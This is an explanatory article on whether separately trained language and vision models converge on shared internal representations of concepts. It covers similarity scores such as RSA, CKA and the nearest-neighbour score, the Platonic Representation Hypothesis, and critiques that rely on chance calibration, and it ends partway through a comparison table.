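# Do language models converge on a shared representation of concepts?

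## How models represent concepts, and how two models are compared

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns to predict text. For each word it processes, the model computes long lists of numbers, and researchers call such a list the model's representation of the word. Measurements suggest that the lists in different models are often related, even though companies train their models separately, with different designs and partly different data.

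In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put each of about 300 English words into the same short sentences, such as "Thinking of the following concept: [word]." They measured how close together each model placed the words, then scored the similarity between models on a scale from 0 to 1. Most pairs of models scored above 0.7 at almost every depth of the network, and the agreement extended to models as different as Meta's Llama 3.1-8B and Google's Gemma 2-9B. The agreement dropped sharply when the researchers scrambled which words went into which sentences, so the words' spelling and position alone cannot explain it.

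A result like this leaves three questions open: whether separately trained models really agree or the measurement exaggerates their similarity, whether any agreement reflects the world, human language or overlapping training data, and whether agreement would amount to understanding. Representational similarity is how closely two models' arrangements of the same items match. Convergence is a rise in that similarity as models grow, improve or train longer, so a single high score is not evidence of convergence.

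### From predicted words to vectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. If the token that actually follows had probability p, the error at that position is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the model's adjustable numbers to lower the average error over a corpus, which for Llama 3 contained 15.6 trillion tokens. Nobody labels wolves as animals for the model, so if its internal representations of wolves and dogs end up close together, that is a result of learning to predict what people write.

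That pressure acts on models' outputs, and these do match closely. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compares the distances between contexts in ten language models of several designs, measuring distance by each model's next-token probabilities. The mean rank correlation between models is 0.88, which is perhaps unsurprising, since all ten had learned the same task. But two networks with similar outputs may still have dissimilar representations, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks.

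The inside of a model consists of layers, stages of computation that follow one another. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token starts as a vector, an ordered list of numbers that one can picture as a point in space or as an arrow to that point. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it on. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, write the step as

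$$h^{i+1} = h^i + F^i(h^i)$$

where $h^i$ is the vector that enters layer i and $F^i$ is that layer's computation, which also draws on the surrounding text. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A word therefore has one representation per layer, and a different set of them in every sentence.

How similar two models appear depends on which layers are compared. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, fed 2,048 web texts to two language models and, for one text about ice climbing, found the ten others with the most similar vectors at each layer. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of these ten neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama shared none with layer 10 of Llama but six with layer 40 of Gemma. Across 24 models, the best-matching layers were at similar relative depths. The similarity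 between neighbours can be superficial, however. Many of those found at the first pair of layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

On the most common account, a concept corresponds to a direction in this space of vectors. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, extracted such directions for 21 emotions. The recipe is to feed a model several short passages describing, say, a sad person, average the vectors at the last token of each passage, and subtract the average over all 21 emotions:

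$$v_{\text{sad}} = \bar h_{\text{sad}} - \bar h_{\text{all}}$$

The remaining arrow points from emotion in general towards sadness. Lee and colleagues explain that adding αv to a layer's output, where v is such an arrow and α sets the strength, makes the model more likely to show the concept or behaviour in its text. When used this way, v is usually called a steering vector.

Representing a concept as a single arrow is still a simplification. Hu and colleagues measured how the representations of about 1,000 words move when the sentence around them changes, for instance from a neutral one to one about feelings. The most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation in movement. Each word moves largely in its own way, though concrete words vary less in direction than abstract ones.

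### Why distances and not coordinates

Suppose two models place four words in a plane, where real models use thousands of dimensions.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| wolf | (4, 2) | (−2, 4) |
| cat | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| jellyfish | (0, 5) | (−5, 0) |

The two models give every word different coordinates. The arrow to "dog" in model A is at right angles to the arrow to "dog" in model B, and the same is true of the other three words, so the cosine of the angle between the arrows, the usual measure of their similarity, is zero for every word. But model B is just model A after a quarter turn, so all six distances between words are the same in both models. For example, dog is 1 unit from wolf and 2 from cat, and wolf is 5 from jellyfish. A rotation, which here includes mirror images, changes the coordinates but preserves every distance.

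Training does not fix the axes of a representation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that a network with suitably random starting weights is as likely to learn one rotation of a representation as another. Models also differ in how many numbers their vectors contain (3,072 in Llama 3.2-3B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1-8B), so their coordinates often can't be paired. Researchers instead compare the distances between vectors within each model. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University describes this as measuring "the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026).

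Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score that ignores stretching and skewing of the space, as well as rotation, breaks down when the vectors have at least as many numbers as there are items to compare. With 300 words and 4,096 numbers per word, such a score would make practically any two models look identical. One might want to ignore stretching and skewing because a later layer could undo them, provided they lose no information.

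### Three scores

Take n items and two models, f and g. The oldest of the three scores in common use is representational similarity analysis, or RSA. It lists the distances d between all pairs of items in each model and correlates the two lists:

$$\text{RSA}(f,g) = \text{corr}\big(\{d_f(i,j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d_g(i,j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed RSA for neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), because nobody could say which unit of a computer model corresponds to which channel of a brain recording. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that the table of distances captures which distinctions a brain or model emphasises and which it plays down. With ordinary or cosine distances, RSA ignores rotation and overall size. Many researchers use Spearman's correlation to compare two tables,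 which keeps only the rank order of the distances and so also ignores the size of the gaps between them.

Jeong's 21 emotions give 210 distances per model. The lists of distances from five model families correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. The base version of a sixth model, Gemma-3 1B, correlated at only about 0.20 with every other model. Its vectors all point in nearly the same direction, and Jeong treats the low figure as unreliable rather than as a sign of a different arrangement. RSA results also depend on every choice made in computing the vectors. Within Mistral 7B, the arrangement of vectors taken while the model processed passages correlated at just 0.09 with the arrangement taken while it generated text. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison on 20,000 tokens, using each token's initial vector, and found high correlations between most models of the same family but low ones within Gemma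 2. Even the high correlations are weak evidence of independent agreement, since models of one family probably share much of their training data.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, starts from inner products instead of distances. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the vectors for items i and j in model f, which is large when both arrows are long and point the same way; $L_{ij}$ is its counterpart in model g. After subtracting row and column averages, which the bars indicate,

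$$\text{CKA}(f,g) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA scores run from 0 to 1. Rotating, shifting or uniformly resizing the whole cloud of points leaves the score unchanged, but stretching the space along one axis changes it. Every pair of items counts, and pairs with large entries count most, so two models can score well even when items have different close neighbours in each. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found CKA too strict for their purposes in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, because the exact similarity of unrelated items, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be worth matching. Their first trials with CKA showed only a very weak trend towards agreement, even between models trained on the same kind of data.

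They turned to the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item, find its k nearest neighbours in each model, count how many appear in both sets, divide by k, and average over the items:

$$m_k(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_f(i)\cap N_g(i)|}{k}$$

A small case shows how it behaves. Let two models, P and Q, place five animals on a line. In P, dog is at 0, wolf at 1, cat at 3, trout at 7 and jellyfish at 9. In Q, dog is at 0, cat at 1, wolf at 4, trout at 6 and jellyfish at 9. With k = 2:

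| Item | Nearest two in P | Nearest two in Q | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| wolf | dog, cat | trout, cat | 1 |
| cat | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 |
| trout | jellyfish, cat | wolf, jellyfish | 1 |
| jellyfish | trout, cat | trout, wolf | 1 |

The models share 7 of a possible 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.7. All of dog's neighbours count as shared, even though its closest is wolf in one model and cat in the other, because the score ignores order within the set. It also ignores how far away the neighbours are and any beyond the k-th.

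Much of the 0.7 score could arise by chance. If Q's k neighbours for each item were drawn at random from the n − 1 other items, each of the item's neighbours in P would have a k/(n − 1) chance of being among them. The expected score would also be k/(n − 1), which here is 2/4, or 0.5. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and n = 1,024 to compare language models with vision models, which lowers the expected score to 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. With those settings, a score of 0.1 would be about ten times the score expected by chance, although nine neighbours in ten would still differ.

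The other two scores give different numbers for the same five animals.

| Score | P against Q | Average if the items are shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest-neighbour, k = 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| CKA | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| RSA (Spearman) | 0.62 | 0.00 |

A CKA of 0.7 in one paper and a neighbour score of 0.7 in another do not indicate the same degree of similarity. The CKA expected by chance also depends on the length of the vectors, which is one reason some researchers apply calibration, a correction based on the scores from shuffled pairings. The neighbour score has variants too. The version in Klabunde and colleagues' survey divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined, which would turn Wolfram and Schein's seven out of ten into 7/13, or 0.54.

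### Comparing networks before 2024

Comparing networks through their similarity structure goes back at least to Laakso and Cottrell in 2000, whose work Kornblith and colleagues built on. In 2015 Li and colleagues, studying what they called convergent learning, matched networks neuron by neuron. They correlated the activity of every neuron in one network with that of every neuron in another and paired those that correlated most strongly. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Li's team also tried looser versions in which one neuron could correspond to several. CKA, introduced in 2019, doesn't require pairing neurons. Kornblith and colleagues used it to match the layers of networks that had started from different random numbers. They also found that wider networks learned more similar representations, and that networks trained on different datasets resembled each other in their early layers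 but not later ones.

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi tried in 2015, tests whether one network can use what another has computed. The researcher joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another with a simple connecting layer, and trains only that layer. If the hybrid performs well, the two representations are compatible, apart from differences the connecting layer can correct, including some stretching that CKA would count as a difference. Lenc and Vedaldi joined vision networks trained on two different image collections, one of objects and one of places, with little loss in performance. Bansal and colleagues extended the method in 2021 and named the possibility that all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. Most of this evidence concerned vision. Apart from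 research on translating between word-vector spaces, systematic comparisons of language models were only beginning, and their results were uneven. In *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023), two sizes of the multilingual model XLM-R shared on average 60 of a token's 100 nearest neighbours, while the smallest BLOOM model shared only 5 to 10 with any other model. The following year, Huh and colleagues went further and proposed that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

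## The case that models converge on a single model of the world

The current debate began with a 2024 position paper by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They argue that neural networks with different training data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". Such a model captures how likely events in the world are, and how likely they are to occur together. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In the analogy, texts and photographs are shadows cast by the world.

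Huh and colleagues claim that networks come to share a model of the events behind their data. This goes further than the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all good networks are alike, because networks could become alike just by absorbing the same quirks of the same dataset. As Quanta Magazine explains, similarity between models trained on different datasets is therefore stronger evidence for the claim than similarity between models trained on the same one, and similarity across modalities (kinds of data, such as text and images) is the strongest. Isola told the magazine that half his field found the idea obvious and the other half found it obviously wrong.

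### The evidence from vision and language models

Huh and colleagues first compared vision models with each other. They tested 78 networks on 19 image-classification tasks and counted a task as solved if a network reached 80 per cent of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the networks by how many tasks they solved and computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places. The networks that solved many tasks resembled each other closely, while the weak ones varied. However, 49 of the 78 networks share one small design and one training method, and differ only in their training images, some of which were synthetic. A network may have been both weak and unusual because it had learned from artificial patterns, so the comparison can't fully separate skill from exposure to ordinary photographs.

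Huh and colleagues compared 11 language models, from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, with five kinds of vision model, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They measured how closely each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model matched its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The better a language model predicted a sample of web text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures, and the relationship was roughly linear. Larger vision models also resembled the language models more. CLIP scored highest, as expected, since it learns from images together with their captions.

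Even so, the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or about 1.6 shared neighbours in ten, against 0.1 by chance. The score also depends on how one extracts the vectors. Huh and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a caption, and found no strong signal when they used the last token alone. They also compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. This favours deeper models, which have more layers to compare, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for that bias. The upward trend may also have ended, since *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), a larger retest, found that it does not extend to recent models.

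Language models whose representations were more similar to those of the vision model DINOv2 also did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Huh and colleagues take this as support for convergence, since a more accurate model of reality should be more useful. But larger language models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation would probably appear even if similarity to a vision model did nothing to improve performance.

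### Many tasks

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that could make models converge. The first is the number of tasks. Each task a model must perform rules out some representations, so the more tasks it has, the fewer representations will work. They count next-token prediction as many tasks, since continuing a text may require arithmetic in one place and geography in another.

However, a shrinking set of solutions may still contain more than one. It would shrink to a single solution only if the tasks settled every distinction that a representation could make. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) states this condition formally as a requirement that the tasks together span the space that underlies the data. If every question about apples concerned their weight or price, a model could place red and green apples anywhere in its representation.

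Tasks also constrain only a model's outputs. Suppose the last step of a model multiplies its representation h by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix A,

$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh$$

so a second model with representation Ah and last step WA⁻¹ gives exactly the same answers. If A stretches the space in some directions, the two models arrange their items at different distances. Performance on tasks can therefore determine what information a representation contains, but something else, such as the training procedure, has to determine the distances.

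Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this pressure in a small artificial world built from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Transformers learned to answer geometric questions, such as how far apart two cities are or whether two line segments cross. They were given code numbers for the cities and the correct answers, but never the coordinates. Models trained on one task each arranged the cities very differently, in threads for distance and in broken clusters for compass direction. Repeated runs on the same task also varied a good deal. Park then trained models on two or three tasks each and compared only those with no task in common. The CKA between them rose to about 0.85 in the later layers. Accuracy by itself does not explain the rise, because the single-task models were also accurate, except on one task that no model could learn alone.

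Park calls this partial evidence for the hypothesis, which seems right. Park did not vary the network's design, and all seven tasks were functions of the same coordinates, so the experiment had a shared world built into it. Huh and colleagues need to show that the many tasks implicit in web text have a similar common core.

### Larger capacity

The second pressure toward convergence is model size. If one best representation exists, small networks may be unable to express it, and they will then settle on different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it. Size leads to a single solution only if there is a single optimum, training finds it, and networks with different objectives share it. If several solutions are equally good, larger networks could converge less, because they can express more of those solutions.

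Networks with identical behaviour can differ internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the two give the same output for every pixel. One network evolved in Picbreeder, a search with no fixed target. The other learned the picture by gradient descent, the usual method of repeated small corrections. The evolved network kept the features of the picture largely separate, while the other split them into redundant, entangled pieces.

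The example shows that the same outputs don't require the same representations. It is weaker evidence about language models, which all learn by gradient descent and from far more data than a single picture. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that similarity in vision and language models generally rises with capacity, even after calibration, but that the rise weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances.

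### A bias toward simple solutions

Huh and colleagues recognize that capacity is not enough to make networks converge. Under the first two pressures alone, a network with a billion adjustable numbers could still detect dogs in some elaborate way of its own. Their third pressure is a bias toward simple solutions, which they expect to be stronger in larger networks. This bias would force networks toward one solution if there were a single simplest solution and it were the same for networks of different designs.

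The standard for simplicity is a problem even in theory. A classic approach ranks hypotheses by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses them. But *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that the ranking depends on the programming language, and that with finite data one could choose a language to suit any notion of simplicity. The amount of data also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule's description and the length of the description needed for whatever the rule fails to predict. A crude shortcut gives a shorter total description when there are few examples, but its errors add up as examples increase, until a more complex rule gives a shorter total. Two networks with the same bias toward simplicity could therefore rely on different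 features because one had more data.

Whether there is a single simplest solution depends on the kind of solution. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies abstract machines with hidden states, which take in an action, emit an output and move to a new state. A machine with two states can print 010101 and so on, and so can a machine with four, which can be turned into the smaller one by merging its states in pairs. But machines with the same behaviour do not always reduce to the same smallest machine in this way, and Cifuentes proves that some remain far apart even if small errors are allowed.

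A unique smallest machine does exist for two restricted types. In the first, the next state follows from the current state, action and output. In the second, called "linear" machines, the states are vectors. Cifuentes suspects that neural networks tend towards linear machines because their representations are already vectors, but no experiment has found one inside a modern model. Even a linear machine would not fix the distances, because the smallest one is unique only up to an invertible change of coordinates, which can stretch the space as the matrix A did above.

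A simple solution might also be wrong about the world. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the classical proof linking simplicity to success on new data is about the simplicity of whole classes of models. Explanations of why neural networks succeed rely on the simplicity of individual models, and no such proof exists for individual models.

### Why similarity would equal mutual information

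The pressures suggest that there is an endpoint, but not what it is. Huh and colleagues therefore describe an idealised world and work out exactly which representation one kind of learner would converge to in it. They present the result as one candidate among several.

The world is a sequence of separate events, drawn from an unknown probability distribution. A learner receives only observations of these events, such as images or words. Observation is one-to-one, meaning that an event always produces the same observation and no two events share one.

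Write P(a) for the probability of observation a, and P(a, b) for the probability that two observations drawn from within a short stretch of time are a and b. The learner is contrastive. It receives pairs of observations, some from the same stretch of time and some drawn independently, and learns to tell the two sorts apart, using only the inner product of the two vectors. If both sorts are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a and b came from the same stretch as P(a, b) divided by P(a)P(b). The learner does best when the inner product equals the logarithm of those odds:

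$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information of a and b. It is positive when a and b occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and negative when they occur together less often. The constant c is zero for an equal mixture of pairs and nonzero otherwise.

One-to-one observation then does the rest. Images of two events have the same probabilities as the events, and so do the words for them. A learner that receives images and a learner that receives words must therefore reach the same inner products, except perhaps for c. And c cancels out of the distances, because

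$$\|f(a)-f(b)\|^2 = \langle f(a),f(a)\rangle + \langle f(b),f(b)\rangle - 2\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle$$

The two learners' representations can differ only by a rotation and a shift.

Suppose that a red apple and a basket each have probability 0.1 and occur together with probability 0.04. If they were independent, that probability would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The ratio is 0.04/0.01 = 4, and log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Given this pair, the ideal learner would put the odds at 4 to 1 that both came from the same stretch of time. Since the words "red apple" and "basket" occur with the same probabilities as the objects, the value is 2 bits whether the learner sees the objects or reads about them.

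The algebra is correct, but *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that it explains real models. Co-occurrence probabilities may differ between training sets, and especially between modalities. The table of mutual information also covers billions of items, whereas each vector contains at most about 4,000 numbers. Inner products of such short vectors can reproduce the table only if it is highly redundant, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that it is.

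Some tables can't be reproduced by vectors of any length. If day and night strictly alternate, a day is more likely to be next to a night than next to another day within a short enough stretch of time. The mutual information between day and night can then be higher than that of day with itself or night with itself, and the formula above gives a negative squared distance. Huh and colleagues prove that this can't happen in a sufficiently smooth world, but acknowledge that their condition is somewhat strict.

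Training also differs from the idealised version. CLIP and similar models adjust a scaling factor as they learn, which changes the best solution. Bangachev and colleagues' last objection, which matters most here, is that large language models predict the next token instead of sorting pairs, so it is unclear what the result implies for them. Later theorems, including those in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), start from other assumptions.

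### When observations lose information

Real observations are not one-to-one. On their project page, Huh and colleagues give the example of the word "apple", which can mean a red or a green fruit. Suppose green apples also have probability 0.1 but occur with baskets only as often as chance would predict, and writers call both kinds "apple".

| Observation | Probability | Together with a basket | Mutual information with "basket" |
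|---|---|---|---|
| Image of a red apple | 0.1 | 0.04 | 2 bits |
| Image of a green apple | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 bits |
| The word "apple" | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.32 bits |

The image learner has two values, 2 and 0, where the text learner has one, log₂(0.05/0.02) = 1.32. More training will not make the two learners agree, because the text contains no information about the difference.

Huh and colleagues accept that their proof fails here and suggest a weaker version, in which two models would agree only up to a cap set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. As a first test, they had a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths. The longer the caption, the more the language models' representations resembled the vision models'. They left open whether the cap matters in practice, and *Back into Plato's Cave* finds that it does.

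Captions also vary. Five people who describe the same photograph will mention different things, and a language model's representation of any one caption reflects that person's choices as well as the scene. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates the two effects by writing the measured CKA as a product:

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{measured}} = \text{CKA}^{*} \times A_{\text{image}} \times A_{\text{text}}$$

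CKA* is the similarity we would measure if we averaged over infinitely many captions and views of each scene. The two A factors, between 0 and 1, measure how reliably a single image or caption represents its scene. If A for text were 0.5, two models with perfectly matching averages would score only 0.5.

Kutlu compared one vision model with 16 language models on 3,200 photographs and 5,000 video clips. For the clips, the similarity he predicted from just two captions came within 0.004 of the similarity he measured after averaging 6, 12 or 18. Correcting for differences between captions changed the ranking of the models. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters outscored every language model with 7 billion. After correction, it fell behind the Pythia family of language models on the clips. Within that family, the uncorrected similarity fell as the models grew, mostly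 because the larger ones represented different captions of the same scene less consistently. A trend with model size may therefore reflect the captions as much as the models. Averaging removes the differences between captions, but it cannot recover details that no caption-writer mentioned.

### The study of colour

Huh and colleagues checked their idea on colour, using the CIELAB system as the standard of human perception. Equal distances between colours in CIELAB correspond roughly to equal differences to the eye. For images, they counted how often each pair of colours occurred within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs, and computed the pair's mutual information. For text, they put 20 colour words into short sentences such as "This color is red" and took the vectors from two language models, RoBERTa and a contrastive model called SimCSE. They then laid the colours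 out in three dimensions to preserve the distances, and rotated and resized each layout to fit CIELAB. The image layout and both text layouts looked much like the perceptual one.

This result is striking for models that have never received an image, but it covers only 20 words, and the comparison is by eye. The image half of the comparison also uses a table of counts instead of a vision model. The result shows that photographs and text contain similar statistics about colour, which the hypothesis requires, but not that vision and language networks converge on them.

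The text half repeats an earlier finding. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the distances between colour words in language models with human perception. It also found that how well the two matched depended partly on how the words are used, including how strongly a word is tied to set phrases. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) mentions related findings for other language models.

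Later measurements give weaker evidence of convergence. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) tested six newer models on thousands of colour descriptions that people had written in several languages. CKA between the models' arrangements and CIELAB was between 0 and 0.2, peaking in the early to middle layers and dropping sharply towards the output. Within a model, the arrangements for different languages matched each other better, at 0.15 to 0.7. The low scores don't contradict the earlier study, because some of the descriptions were fanciful ("garden's darkest night") and a model can hardly place those as precisely as "red". But the results suggest that much of the colour structure in these models comes from the way people talk about colour.

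### The limits that Huh and colleagues concede

Huh and colleagues conclude that, if the hypothesis is right, images should help train language models, text should help train vision models, and larger models should make fewer false statements, provided the training data cover the world well enough. They also list cases where the hypothesis may not hold.

Some information exists in only one modality. They doubt that language can convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the four, makes a similar argument in Quanta Magazine. He says that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, but that much else in the world is hard to translate between modalities, which is why people visit art museums instead of just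 reading the catalogue.

The argument also applies only to systems that must do many different tasks. A program that predicts protein structure and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and a shortcut with no basis in reality may be more efficient for a narrow task. Robotics has not converged on a standard way to represent the state of the world, which Huh and colleagues attribute partly to expensive hardware and the shortage of data it causes.

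Their last concession is that the similarity could have another cause. AI researchers often aim for systems that reason and perform like people, and they favour designs that run well on available chips. Both habits could make models resemble each other and us, even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible.

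## The case that models share relations between items but not distances

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić agree with Huh's team that models are growing more alike, but only in which items they represent as close neighbours. They attribute most of the apparent similarity in the overall arrangement of items to the way researchers measure it. They call their view the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things in his *Categories*.

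Brbić's team presents the Aristotelian hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one. If two models have the same distances between items, each item must also have the same neighbours in both, but models can share neighbours without sharing distances. The Platonic hypothesis therefore implies the Aristotelian one, and evidence about neighbours supports only the weaker, Aristotelian hypothesis. According to *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news article from Brbić's university, EPFL, her team contacted Huh's before publishing and found the response constructive. Brbić says in the article that the project began with the question of why a score should show any similarity between two random, untrained models.

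### Why larger models score higher by chance

One reason is width, the number of numbers in a model's vectors. Suppose that two models give each item a vector of d random numbers, and that the models have nothing to do with each other. In each model's table of inner products, an item's product with itself is a sum of d squares, which comes to about d. Its product with another item is a sum of positive and negative terms that largely cancel, leaving something around √d. Both tables therefore have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and CKA counts the matching diagonals as agreement. For n items, the score comes out at roughly

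$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 items, unrelated vectors of 768 numbers would score about 0.43, and unrelated vectors of 4,096 numbers about 0.80. Real representations vary mostly in fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower but still rise with width. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths within two families, always on the same 1,024 pictures. The threshold for exceeding chance correlated at 0.88 with a pair's combined width.

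The distortion persists even when the models are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the true CKA of two models is 0.25, for example, the measured value can still approach 1 as the vectors gain dimensions and the number of items stays fixed. The nearest-neighbour score largely avoids this problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. RSA also avoids it, with a chance level near zero.

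Depth is the other source of distortion. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so many report only the best-matching pair, as Huh and colleagues did. Two models of 12 layers offer 144 pairs of layers, while a model of 32 layers and one of 40 offer 1,280. The best of many noisy scores will be higher than a typical one even if no two layers correspond. If chance scores have mean μ and typical spread σ, the expected best of M scores obeys

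$$E[\text{best}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where C is a constant. Going from 144 pairs to 1,280 raises the second term by only a fifth, so depth alone does limited damage. But deeper models also tend to be wider, which raises the chance score of each pair of layers before anyone picks the best.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct both distortions with one procedure, which works for any similarity score:

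1. Compute the score as usual, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the items of one model, so that a picture of a bridge may end up with the caption of a portrait. Use the same shuffle in every layer, and repeat the whole computation, search included.
3. Do this several hundred times (they used between 200 and 500 shuffles).
4. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one and find the threshold τ that only the top 5 per cent exceed.
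5. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

An observed similarity score of 0.30 with a chance threshold of 0.20 gives a calibrated score of (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.125. If a larger model scores 0.40 but its threshold is 0.33, its calibrated score is 0.07/0.67, or about 0.10. The larger model's calibrated score is lower despite its higher observed score, because the threshold increased more than the observed score did.

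The search for the best layers has to be repeated for each shuffle. When Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately and picked the best afterwards, unrelated models still scored higher the more layers they had. The procedure also assumes that the items are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames from one film, the shuffling has to account for the groups.

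Calibration sets zero at "no relation between the items", which is easy to exceed. Two models that both responded only to caption length would score above zero.

### The retest with vision and language models

The team then repeated Huh's comparison with the same 1,024 pictures and captions. They paired each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs, and measured how strongly each similarity score rose with the language model's skill. No pair contained two language models, so the results don't directly measure agreement between language models.

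| Score | Correlation with language skill, before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, unbiased version | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes distance measures the difference that remains between two sets of points after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. Calibrating it takes a lot of computation, so its figures come from only 48 of the pairs. The unbiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonal entries that cause the problem with width.

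All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both CKA and the neighbour score. But the upward trend in CKA largely disappeared, as Gröger and colleagues note, so on this measure the models are similar but not converging. The remaining correlation of 0.45 could well be due to chance, since the 204 pairs involve only 12 language models.

The result was similar for video. On 1,024 clips, calibrated CKA showed no trend with model size. The neighbour score rose with language-model size, but only when the video model was one of the two largest. Smaller video models seemed to limit the score whatever language model they were paired with.

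To show that models share neighbours but not local distances, the team used a variant of CKA that counts only items very close together and depends on exactly how close they are. At the narrowest setting, most pairs of models scored no better than chance. It would be a mistake to rely on this test, though.

The test could detect little at that setting because almost no two items were near enough to count. Each item resembled only itself, so raw scores were close to 1 for every pair. At wider settings, similarity above chance reappeared.

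### Separating scale from distance

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, Junwon You, Mihyun Jang and colleagues argue that the retest compared two scores that differ in more than one way. The nearest-neighbour score is local and considers only which items go together, while CKA is global and depends on numerical distances. Either difference could explain why one score keeps its trend and the other loses it, so they test the missing combinations of these properties.

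| | Which items go together | How far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | nearest-neighbour score | the same, with each shared neighbour weighted by agreement on its distance |
| Global | spanning-tree overlap | the same, with each shared link weighted by agreement on its length |

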